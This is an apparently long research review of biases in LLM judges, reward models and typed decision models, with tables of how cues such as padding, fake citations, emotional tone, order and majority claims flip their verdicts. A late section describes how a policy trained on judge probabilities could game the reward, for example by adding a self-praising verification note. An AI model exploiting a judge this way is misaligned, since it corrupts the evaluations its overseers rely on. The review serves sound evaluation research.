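For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this is (291 × 11.2 + 380 × 3.1 + … + 297 × 12.7) / 3,004, or 8.5%. The generative judges' figures in the last column were recalculated this way and do not appear in the paper. The published figures for scalar judges already cover only the nine cues.

| Judge | Kind | Published overall rate (%) | Rate over nine shared cues (%) |
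|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | Prompted | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 22.2 | 20.8 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Scalar | 23.0 | 23.0 |
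| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | Scalar | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 26.9 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Scalar | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM | Scalar | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Selene-1-Mini-8B | Fine-tuned | 23.9 | 27.6 |
| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned | 31.6 | 33.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prompted | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned | 38.5 | 46.7 |
| Prometheus-7B | Fine-tuned | 42.4 | 51.8 |

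Kimi K2 moves from behind the two Skywork-V2 models to ahead of them because its two worst cues, position and majority claims, are no longer counted. Sampling error for the best judges is a little over one point either way, so DeepSeek-R1 is level with the Skywork-V2 models.

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 support the conclusion that prompted judges are more robust than scalar models, but the evidence for prompted judges as a group is much weaker. The seven prompted judges average 17.7%, with individual rates from 8.5% to 34.5%, and the seven scalar models average 20.2%. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, are also much larger than the scalar models, which have about 8 billion. The two small prompted judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, have rates of 20.8% and 24.6%, well within the scalar range.

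Zhou and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from reasoning and from greater capacity and knowledge. However, Kimi K2 has a low rate even without an extended chain of reasoning.

### Judges built from the same base model

Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with a judging prompt and also tested Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model made from it. The scalar model has the lower rate on all nine shared cues, averaging 11.4% against 20.8% for the prompted model. Most of the difference comes from length (12.5% against 41.2%), sycophancy (10.5% against 26.9%) and race (18.0% against 29.5%). The two are almost level on formatting, at 22.2% and 22.4%.

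This comparison removes the difference in size, but the scalar model was still trained on 26 million preference pairs that the prompted judge was not trained on. The scalar model also scored each response alone, while the prompted judge compared two, and comparing responses tends to make judges more sensitive to style.

Results from two judges that Zhou and colleagues trained suggest the opposite. Both judges started from Qwen2.5-7B and learned from the same source of ordinary preference data, the GRAM set of about 65,000 pairs. The generative judge had a bias sensitivity rate of 20.7% over twelve cues, and the scalar judge had 33.3% over nine. The different sets of cues cannot explain this gap. If the generative judge had never changed a verdict on the three extra cues, its rate over the other nine would be 20.7 × 4,504 / 3,004, or 31.0%, which is still lower than the scalar judge's rate.

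The margin could be small in that extreme case, and a scalar judge trained on the same data with a different loss had a rate of 30.4%. The generative judge also went through two training stages that had no counterpart in the scalar judge's training. It first imitated written judgments by GPT-4o and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for choosing the response that people preferred.

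Neither pair isolates the effect of the output head. Together they suggest that a scalar model can pick up more bias than a generative judge from a modest set of ordinary preference data, but is not inherently more biased.

### Gender and race statements

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that scalar judges are particularly vulnerable to gender and race cues, and the group averages support this. Adding a gender statement to the better response overturned an average of 25.9% of the scalar judges' correct verdicts and 18.4% of the generative judges'. For race, the averages were 31.5% and 23.9%.

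Three related scalar models produce this difference: the Llama-3.1-8B-Base, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B reward models released with the benchmark RewardBench 2. They average 33.7% for gender and 45.8% for race. The other four scalar models average 20.0% for gender, which is close to the generative judges, and 20.9% for race, which is below them.

In the matched pair, the scalar Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B has rates of 19.0% and 18.0%, compared with 21.7% and 29.5% for prompted Qwen3-8B. o4-mini, at 18.9% and 25.5%, also does no better than the scalar model. These results contradict the claim about scalar judges as a type. But gender and race are still among the worst cues for both Skywork-V2 models, so the curation that made them resistant to fake citations and confident language was less effective against identity cues.

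The test comes from earlier work on scalar models by Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained reward models on several open datasets and found racial and gender bias with every architecture they tried, which suggests that the models learn the bias from the data. Augmenting the data reduced the bias. The three related models fit this explanation, because they have similar rates for gender despite their different starting points.

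It is harder to tell how much of the effect is prejudice. A judge might mark down a response that begins "I am a woman" and then answers a question about decimals just because the first sentence is irrelevant. JudgeBiasBench compares this response with one that has no added sentence. Opening the better response with a harmless sentence such as "I am a person" would show how much of the drop comes from irrelevance.

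### The effect of preference data

The clearest evidence for the role of data comes from two scalar models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM and Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Both pick the better response in about 83% of the original pairs, but their bias sensitivity rates are 23.3% and 11.4%, respectively. Comparing only their accuracy on unaltered responses would miss this difference.

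The two models also differ in the direction of their flips. Across the 3,004 altered pairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM changed 588 verdicts from right to wrong and 161 from wrong to right, a net loss of 14 percentage points of accuracy. Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's flips nearly balanced, for a net loss of 1.5 points. The twofold difference in bias sensitivity rate therefore understates how much more the cues shift the first model towards the worse response.

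Scores also changed in pairs where the higher-scoring response may have stayed the same. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM, the average score gap between the better and the worse response fell from 1.44 to 0.92. For the five scalar models outside the Skywork-V2 series, the gap shrank by 30% to 45%.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the more robust models, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, with the plain Bradley–Terry loss and put their effort into the data. Human annotators, with access to search engines and other tools, verified a set of preference pairs. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. After each round, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model, found the verified pairs it got wrong, and collected more pairs like them. Eight rounds produced about one million pairs. An automatic stage then filtered a much larger public collection,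 and the final training set had 26 million pairs.

In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a single-round test, filtering by language models raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for filtering by human annotators.

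These ablations measured general benchmark scores, so they do not show which step reduced bias. The older Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 allows a rough comparison because it has the same base model but was trained on only about 80,000 pairs. From the older version to the newer, the formatting rate fell from 46.8% to 20.4% and the assertiveness rate from 21.6% to 6.3%, but the race rate fell only from 24.0% to 21.1%. Liu and colleagues used more than 40 public sources, which may have included some HelpSteer3 pairs. That could have raised accuracy on the original pairs, but it would not by itself teach a model to ignore cues that Gemini added later.

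### Why fine-tuned generative judges do worst

Over the nine shared cues, the four fine-tuned generative judges are among the five most biased of the eighteen models tested. Some of them look less biased in their published overall rates because those rates include cues outside the responses, which affect them less. Auto-J, for example, averages 22.1% over majority claims, apparent reflection and position, compared with 46.7% over the shared cues.

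For six of the seven style cues, Prometheus lost more than half of its correct verdicts. That is worse than choosing at random, so the cues drew it towards the worse response. Length and concreteness had the same effect on Auto-J, which lost about three quarters of its correct verdicts on those cues.

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuning on a single judging task turns a language model into a classifier that overfits its training data. In their experiments, a model that only predicted the label did as well as one that generated its judgment as text. The classifiers' outputs also correlated more closely with one another than with GPT-4's. If the written verdict adds little, a fine-tuned generative judge should pick up the same shortcuts as a scalar model trained on similar data. JudgeLM's rate of 33.7% is indeed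 close to the 31% to 33% of the scalar judges that Zhou and colleagues trained with a margin loss on ordinary preferences.

Fine-tuning does not always cause overfitting, and two fine-tuned judges are more robust than the models they came from. Selene, which its developers fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, has a rate of 23.9% over all twelve cues, compared with 31.6% for the prompted Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 26.9% to 20.7% when Zhou and colleagues trained it on preference data without any examples aimed at bias.

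The poor result is partly due to the judges' age. JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus date from 2023 and 2024 and use weaker base models than Llama-3.1-8B. They also learned mainly by imitating GPT-4's judgments. Zhou and colleagues found that a small imitation stage alone barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's rate, from 26.9% to 26.4%, and that reinforcement learning brought most of the improvement. This is only weak evidence about judges that learned from many more examples.

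Selene's newer base model does not remove the problem either. Selene picked the better response in 75.2% of the original pairs, almost the same as prompted Qwen3-8B at 75.8%. But formatting overturned 47.9% of its correct verdicts and assertiveness overturned 43.8%, about twice the rates for Qwen3-8B.

### Training judges to resist the cues

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce bias in both kinds of judge by adding training examples in which a wrong response has an attractive cue. GPT-4o wrote responses with subtle errors and a prominent cue, then checked that the original better response was still preferable. This check removed 11.9% of the examples. The researchers trained the generative judge through imitation and reinforcement learning, as before. They trained the scalar judges with a contrastive loss, which compares the better response with the ordinary worse one and the ones with cues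 at the same time.

The table compares this training with ordinary preference data and with OffsetBias, an earlier method that adds attractive but wrong responses without targeting each cue separately. All figures are percentages. As before, the generative rates cover twelve cues and the scalar rates cover nine.

| Judge | Training data | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | Bias sensitivity rate |
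|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Generative, Qwen2.5-7B | OffsetBias | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 |
| Generative, Qwen2.5-7B | Cue examples | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5-7B | OffsetBias | 77.4 | 60.9 | 29.6 |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5-7B | Cue examples | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Scalar, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
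| Scalar, Llama-3.1-8B | OffsetBias | 78.4 | 63.5 | 27.7 |
| Scalar, Llama-3.1-8B | Cue examples | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

After training on the cue examples, both kinds of judge performed about equally well, which again suggests that data matter more than output format. But all three judges became more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals, whereas a judge that ignored the cues should have been about equally accurate on both. The most likely explanation is that the judges learned to mark down responses that carry a cue. This helps in most of the benchmark, where the style cues are always on the worse response, as they are in the added training examples.

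In ordinary use, good responses also contain citations, headings and confident statements, so a judge that penalises these features would make new mistakes. Gemini's rewriting may also have made some of the worse responses easier to recognise. Adding each style cue to the better response instead would distinguish the two explanations.

On JudgeBench, which consists of difficult questions with an objectively better answer, all three judges were 2.6 to 4.0 points less accurate than with ordinary training. On three other benchmarks, the two scalar judges improved slightly, while the generative judge lost 0.7 to 2.5 points on each.

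Adding more cue pairs made the generative judge worse. With one cue pair for every four ordinary pairs, its bias sensitivity rate was 10.8% and its agreement with human preferences on RMB, a general benchmark for reward models, was 60.7%. With equal numbers of cue and ordinary pairs, its bias sensitivity rate rose to 11.9% and its agreement fell to 53.2%.

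## Judges that return a probability without an explanation

A typed decision model compares two responses, as generative judges usually do, but returns probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe AI released the first well-known one, Jev, on 15 September 2026, and dozens more with the same interface soon followed. Some share a base model with a generative judge, which makes it easier to see what changes when a judge returns no text.

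### How typed decision models work

*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines these models by their interface. A request contains a "state", which is the material to decide about, and one or more questions with a fixed set of options. For a pairwise judgment, the state holds the user's question and both responses, and the options are A and B. Jev can also score a response on an ordered rubric or give the probability that a statement is true (Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*).

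TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, but *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports comparable performance with a simple recipe. It starts from an open language model and copies the output matrix's rows for the answer letters into a small decision head. It then trains the model with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. If u_A and u_B are the rows for the two letters and h is the hidden representation, the probability of A is

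P(A) = sigmoid((u_A − u_B) · h(question, A, B))

For a scalar reward model with head u, the corresponding probability is

P(A) = sigmoid(u · [h(question, A) − h(question, B)])

A scalar reward model processes each response separately, so the order of the responses cannot affect its scores. A decision model has a single representation of the whole request, including the order of the responses and any remarks about them, so it has to learn to ignore these. Some decision models are exceptions, such as the one in *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which scores each candidate independently of the order.

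Their training also differs from that of reward models. The developer of Kev-4B, a small open decision model, trained it on classification datasets, policy rules and similar material instead of human preferences. The aim is calibration, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.8 should be right 80% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open imitation of Jev's training in which the model picks an answer at random, weighted by its own probabilities. The reward is 1 minus the answer's probability if the answer is right, and the negative of its probability if it is wrong. On average, this training lowers the squared distance between the probabilities and the truth.

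A model can be well calibrated and still rely on surface cues. If responses with citations were often worse in the training data, a model would improve its score by marking them down. Lukassen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between calibration and bias in eight decision models.

### The CALM tests

Lukassen and colleagues based their study on CALM, the set of bias tests by Ye and colleagues. Each test starts with two responses, one of them known to be better, and changes one thing about the responses or the prompt. For some pairs, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two responses to a maths or science question, both reaching the correct answer but one less clear. The other pairs come from five public preference datasets. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the changes that depend on a response's content, such as padding, an emotional tone or a fake citation. The other changes, including majority claims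 and notes about an assistant's identity, use fixed templates.

Nine of CALM's twelve tests apply to decision models. The other three concern a judge's own reasoning or answers, which these models do not write. CALM's released pairs always show the better response first, so a judge biased toward the first response would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore put the better response second in half of the pairs. They also added three tests. Two added padding or a citation to the better response, where a bias against the addition can cause mistakes. The third used a neutral note identifying an assistant as a software engineer.

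In one study, eight decision models and seven generative judges, five of them from 2026, received 13,251 altered prompts once and 972 original prompts twice. The generative judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict. An effect counted as a bias only if the excess was reliably above 5 points, which is a demanding rule. Excluding the test for broken reasoning, 81 of the 88 combinations of decision model and test had a statistically significant excess, but only 43 met this rule.

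The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts as a range from the lowest to the highest model in each group. For broken reasoning, where the verdict should change, it shows the flaws the models overlooked instead.

| Cue | Decision models, excess | Biased (of 8) | 2026 generative judges, excess | Biased (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 24 to 39 | 8 | 29 to 38 | 5 |
| Citation on better response | 8 to 38 | 7 | 26 to 35 | 5 |
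| Citation on worse response | 8 to 18 | 7 | 9 to 32 | 3 |
| Order swapped | 8 to 24 | 8 | 1 to 6 | 0 |
| Majority claim | 3 to 27 | 5 | 1 to 6 | 0 |
| Model names | 2 to 21 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 0 |
| Padding on better response | 2 to 14 | 3 | 10 to 19 | 5 |
| Padding on worse response | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 |
| Broken reasoning | 1 to 12 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 |
| Note about food | 1 to 6 | 0 | 1 to 7 | 1 |
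| Identity note | 2 to 9 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Neutral note | 2 to 5 | 0 | −1 to 2 | 0 |

Each decision model is biased in three to eight tests. Emotional tone and the order of the options affect all eight models, even though they are instructed in the prompt to ignore the order. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) also found that reordering the options changed many more correct decisions than repeating the same request did.

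Identity notes changed barely more verdicts than the neutral note, and results were similar across the six identity groups. The effect therefore seems to come from adding a note, whatever it contains. JudgeBiasBench lacks a control like the neutral note, although its identity statements appear inside the response, while the notes here appear after both responses.

### What the effect of emotional tone means

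Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone reduced the median decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the median 2026 generative judge's accuracy from 97% to 30%. Rewriting the worse response in the same tone had almost no effect. Fearful, sad and angry rewrites changed the most verdicts, while cheerful ones changed about a third of the decision models' verdicts.

Some of this effect may not be bias. The better response in these pairs is better mainly because it is clearer, and an angry rewrite can make it less clear.

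In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) asked GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to check whether the CALM rewrites preserved the final answer and substance of the originals. At least 83% passed in every category except invented quotations, and restricting the tests to rewrites that passed barely changed the results. Subramanian concludes that the effect of tone is a real bias of the judges. However, a rewrite can pass this check and still be less clear than the original, so human ratings of clarity would be better evidence.

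### Comparing decision models with generative judges

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that decision models are more biased than the generative judges of 2026. The average number of biases supports this, at 5.5 per decision model and 4 per generative judge. The mean excess over the twelve tests is less clear evidence because the ranges overlap. It runs from 7.8 to 13.4 for decision models, with a median of 11.5, and from 8.6 to 11.3 for the generative judges, with a median of 9.7.

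Solar Decide, the decision model with the lowest excess, is a poor example of robustness. It changed about one in ten verdicts when given the same preference prompt again, and this inconsistency leads to an underestimate of its excess and widens the intervals.

The tests for order, majority claims and model names account for the difference between the medians. Without them, the median is about 10.6 for decision models and 11.2 for the 2026 generative judges, calculated from the rounded results for each test. Padding the better response lowered median accuracy more for generative judges (from 97% to 85%) than for decision models (from 99% to 94%).

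All three tests leave the wording of the responses unchanged and alter only the information around them. An evaluator can often remove this information by deleting model names and majority claims and by asking in both orders. Averaging the probabilities from both orders cancels the position bias but requires twice as many queries. This averaging changed the accuracy of the eight models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

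The study gives little reason to expect more bias from a decision model than from a generative judge if the evaluator takes these steps. Without them, the difference in bias can be large, especially if the prompt includes votes or ratings.

The results also provide little evidence about scalar reward models, which Lukassen and colleagues left out. The order of responses cannot affect a model that scores each one alone, but tone, citations and padding could.

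### Two decision models and the model they came from

Differences in size and base model complicate comparisons between the two groups. The cleanest comparison is between Qwen3.8-27B, used as a generative judge, and two decision models built on it, Perplexity Decider and Clef. This table gives their excess per 100 verdicts.

| Cue | Qwen3.8-27B, written verdict | Perplexity Decider | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|
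| Majority claim | 6 | 26 | 27 |
| Emotional tone | 35 | 29 | 29 |
| Citation on better response | 29 | 38 | 34 |
| Citation on worse response | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Order swapped | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Model names | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Padding on better response | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Mean of all twelve tests | 8.6 | 11.2 | 11.8 |

The majority claim accounts for more than half of the increase in the mean. It raised the share of verdicts for the response it favoured by 9 points with Qwen, 26 with Perplexity Decider and 27 with Clef. Inconsistency cannot explain these shifts, because random changes would go in both directions and largely cancel out in this measure.

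The difference in order bias between Qwen and Clef is less convincing. Swapping the responses changed 14.8% of Qwen's verdicts and 13.9% of Clef's. Clef's excess is higher only because it never changed a verdict when the comparison was repeated, whereas Qwen changed about 9%.

The stronger effect of the majority claim could come from the additional training for decisions, the form of the request, the missing explanation or how the verdict is read off. The study cannot separate these causes, but some results are relevant to them.

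Much of the majority claim's large effect on Clef depends on the **form of the request**. The main results come from requests that keep CALM's prompt as one block of text. Lukassen and colleagues also put the same words into separate fields for the question, each response and the added note. With separate fields, the majority claim changed 7 of Clef's 100 verdicts instead of 27, close to Qwen's excess of 6. For Perplexity Decider, the number fell only from 26 to 20. However, model names changed more of Clef's verdicts in this layout, 14 of 100 instead of 5.

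The missing explanation is a plausible reason the majority claim changes this judge's verdicts, because a judge that writes an explanation can consider the claim and reject it before choosing. But a missing explanation is not enough on its own, since Solar Decide, Tev1 and D1 also write none, and the claim changed only 3, 4 and 7 of their verdicts, respectively, out of 100 each.

Subramanian's results on order are also mixed. The generative judges in that study returned only a verdict and a probability. On JudgeBench, swapping the responses changed 29.3% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 5.5 but 9.7% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning. For the decision models, it changed between 7.7% and 38.6% of verdicts, so the two kinds of judge overlap in their sensitivity to order when neither gives an explanation. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, where Haiku wrote an explanation, only 15% of its verdicts changed,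 but the questions were different.

Two other comparisons suggest that the **additional training** can make a model less responsive to outside opinions. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) compared seven open decision models with their base models on tasks that include images. Incorrect outside judgments lowered accuracy less for the decision model than for its base model in all seven pairs. Correct judgments also raised it less in six, which suggests that the decision models gave less weight to outside judgments, whether right or wrong.

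Subramanian added a note to the worse response claiming that someone had verified it against a reference solution. The note reversed 32.2% of Kev-4B's correct verdicts and 77.3% of those of Qwen3.5-4B, a generative judge of the same size and model family. Neither result directly contradicts the one for Qwen3.8-27B, because the first involves different tasks and in the second every judge had instructions to ignore claims about grading. But the two results make it unlikely that training for decisions always increases deference to other people's opinions.

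Testing a model without changing its weights could separate these causes. Li and Wagle (2026) show in *LLM-as-Jev* that ordinary language models can serve as decision models without further training, either immediately or after a limited amount of reasoning. Reading the probabilities of A and B directly from Qwen3.8-27B would show how strongly the majority claim affects the model without the extra training or a written explanation. Repeating the test after the model writes an explanation would show how the explanation changes that effect.

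### Prompts that mislead both kinds of judge

Although the two kinds differ in how often some cues affect them, they tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts. Lukassen and colleagues measured this with a statistical model of the log-odds that a verdict changes:

log-odds of a change = effect of the judge and test + effect of the prompt

The first term measures how sensitive a particular judge is to a particular cue, and the second measures how easily verdicts change on a particular prompt. Each prompt has one effect for decision models and another for the 2026 generative judges, and the two correlate at 0.95.

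The correlation concerns the underlying risk of a changed verdict, and individual verdicts vary around that risk, so it does not mean that the judges agree on 95% of changes. On prompts where a judge of one kind changed its verdict, a judge of the other kind also did so 27% of the time, compared with 10% on the remaining prompts. Two decision models gave almost the same figures, 26% and 10%.

The judges can still differ in how biased they are. Perplexity Decider can react to a majority claim four times as often as Qwen while both are most vulnerable on the same prompts, because the first term accounts for the difference in frequency.

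Much of the overlap probably comes from pairs of almost equally good responses, where a slight influence can change any judge's verdict. For each increase of 0.1 in the probability a decision model gave its original choice, the odds of a change fell by about half. Some altered prompts may also contain more than the intended cue. Under emotional tone, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in the generative judges' changes, so some rewrites misled almost all of these judges and others almost none. The rewrites that misled the most judges may be the ones that reduced clarity most.

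Because their biases overlap, decision models and generative judges are of limited use for checking each other. A panel of both can correct for sensitivity to order that only some members have, but its members will often make the same mistake on a misleading rewrite.

### Changes in probability that leave the verdict intact

A cue can move a decision model's probability without changing its verdict, just as it can narrow the gap between two scores from a reward model. When the cue was citations, order, majority claims or emotional tone, the median decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts, about as often as the verdict changed. Sending the same prompt twice moved the probability by only 0.003, so chance cannot explain the shifts. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) also reports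 shifts in probability separately from changed decisions.

A shift in a judge's probability that doesn't change the winner is harmless to an evaluator who needs only the winner. In training, however, the probability itself can be the reward. If the policy's reward is the probability that its response beats a fixed alternative, an increase from 0.20 to 0.40 doubles the reward even though the response still loses. Training will then reinforce whatever produced the increase.

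The direction of the shift determines what a policy would learn. For the median decision model, adding a fake citation to a response lowered that response's probability by 0.12 when it was the worse of the two and by 0.17 when it was the better one. An emotional tone lowered it by 0.27. A policy trained on these probabilities might learn to write neutrally and avoid citations, perhaps including genuine ones, which the study did not test. This is a prediction, because Lukassen and colleagues trained no policy and tested only pairwise comparisons.

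A policy usually cannot add a majority claim to the judge's prompt, but it can write something similar in its own response, such as the verification note that Subramanian tested. The note reversed 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's correct verdicts and 23.3% of Jev 1.14's, but none of DReX-Max's, which was the most robust of the 14 decision models in the study. The choice of decision model could therefore determine whether a policy gains anything from praising its own answers.

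## Experiments that compare judges with and without reasoning

Some open models have a setting that turns reasoning before the answer on or off. The same weights can then be tested as a judge with and without reasoning, which removes differences in base model and training data. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used this setting on three small Qwen3 models. Other studies compare separate models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which differ in their training as well as in whether they reason.

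### One model with reasoning switched on or off

Jayarao and colleagues measured bias in the largest of the three, Qwen3-4B, on 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, using the same prompt with and without reasoning. Each cell below gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same after the cue, first without reasoning and then with it. This is a robustness rate, although they call it consistency.

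| Cue | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 95.3 → 95.3 | 72.8 → 80.0 | 88.9 → 93.4 | 76.4 → 96.4 | 83.4 → 91.3 |
| Claim that 90% prefer one response | 92.2 → 93.4 | 79.2 → 84.4 | 90.3 → 93.7 | 84.5 → 95.5 | 86.6 → 91.8 |
| Assistant named as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 97.7 → 96.9 | 85.7 → 83.7 | 94.9 → 95.7 | 86.5 → 96.6 | 91.2 → 93.2 |
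| Assistant's social group stated | 95.5 → 95.4 | 79.3 → 87.9 | 92.3 → 93.9 | 84.0 → 95.6 | 87.8 → 93.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence about an assistant | 94.7 → 95.4 | 84.1 → 89.1 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 84.4 → 96.6 | 89.2 → 93.8 |
| Worse response padded | – | 59.5 → 71.9 | – | 88.3 → 95.1 | 73.9 → 83.5 |

Reasoning raised the average for every cue and lowered only three of the 22 individual figures. The largest gains were in the Reasoning category, which consists of maths and code. In ordinary chat, reasoning made almost no difference.

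Jayarao and colleagues did not repeat the unaltered prompts, so the table mixes the effect of each cue with chance changes. Both modes sampled their answers at random, and a judge whose answers merely varied less between runs would score higher in every row. The irrelevant sentence, which mentions that an assistant volunteers at an animal shelter, can serve as a rough control. The differences below, which are not in the paper, are the rate for the irrelevant sentence minus the rate for each cue, in percentage points. For padding, the control rate covers only the two categories that the padding rate covers.

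| Cue | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Majority claim | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Assistant named | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Social group stated | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Worse response padded | 10.4 | 9.4 |

Only the order effect clearly shrinks. Padding still changes about nine more verdicts per 100 than the irrelevant sentence does, so most of the ten-point gain under padding seems to come from verdicts being steadier in general. The control is imperfect because the irrelevant sentence may sway the judge a little and the padding test used a separate selection of pairs. Differences of one or two points also mean little with samples of this size.

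Judges are probably steadier with reasoning largely because they are more accurate. This table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on unaltered pairs and the ratio of the computation it used with reasoning to the computation it used without.

| Category | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 1.5× |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 78.8 | 1.9× |
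| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 1.5× |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 2.5× |

A judge that has solved a maths problem has a firm basis for its verdict, so swapping the order of the answers or adding an irrelevant sentence is less likely to change it. Reasoning helped little where the judge was already accurate, as in Chat. Reasoning mainly reduces judgment errors, and robustness to cues improves along with accuracy.

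Reasoning used 1.8 times the computation on average and raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead used 8.2 times the computation and raised accuracy by 4.5 points. These figures count arithmetic operations and understate the delay from reasoning, because a model processes a prompt in parallel but generates its reasoning one token at a time.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made the same on/off comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In their case studies, reasoning improved verdicts that required checking intermediate steps and was redundant when the right choice was obvious. It made verdicts worse when the judge brought in considerations irrelevant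 to the task.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, so their results don't show whether those extra considerations include surface cues. But the results do suggest a risk in the router they propose, which uses reasoning only for comparisons where it is likely to be worthwhile. If the router skips reasoning whenever one response looks obviously better, it may also skip it when a misleading cue makes a bad response look good, though they did not test this.

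### DeepSeek-R1 and V3 under a majority claim

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family that does not. They also compared Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70B, a version of it that DeepSeek trained to reason like R1, a process called distillation. GPT-4o was a third non-reasoning judge. Their example prompt requires a single-letter answer, so the study compares extended reasoning with no written explanation.

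The judges compared response pairs from four preference datasets and answered ten-option exam questions in four subjects, with 100 items from each source. Wang and colleagues ran every test three times and averaged the results.

In the majority test, judges were told that 90% of people preferred the worse response. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

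| Preference dataset | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 45 | 36 | 56 | 44 | 11 |
| Orca-DPO | 36 | 17 | 32 | 35 | 7 |
| Py-DPO | 30 | 16 | 30 | 12 | 7 |
| Truthy-DPO | 19 | 13 | 28 | 20 | 4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 20.5 | 36.5 | 27.8 | 7.3 |

In Wang and colleagues' results, reasoning models lost less accuracy to majority claims than their non-reasoning relatives in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 12 points for R1 and 9 for R1-70B. The exception was Orca-DPO, where R1-70B lost 3 points more than Llama. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning models are no more robust to majority claims than other models.

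The conclusion fits the two groups as a whole better. The three non-reasoning judges lost an average of 25 points and the two reasoning judges lost 24. The averages are this close because GPT-4o lost so little. Reasoning reduced the effect within each model family, but the choice of family mattered more. R1 was still far from robust, and its accuracy on Emerton-DPO fell from 73% to 37%. About 38% of its verdicts changed, nearly all from right to wrong, so chance cannot explain the drop.

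R1 also differs from V3 in training and general ability. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and how often verdicts change when the order is swapped, across eight judges on one benchmark. It describes this as an association, without attributing a cause. A similar association could account for part of R1's advantage, particularly on factual questions, where R1 is much more accurate than V3. It is a weaker explanation for the preference datasets, where the two had similar accuracy before the claim.

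### Factual questions and authority claims

Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models resist majority claims better on factual questions. But in maths, the claim lowered R1's accuracy from 92% to 82% and V3's only from 56% to 54%. R1 remained more accurate because it was better at solving the problems. In chemistry, the claim appeared to raise R1's accuracy by 5 points and lower V3's by 6.

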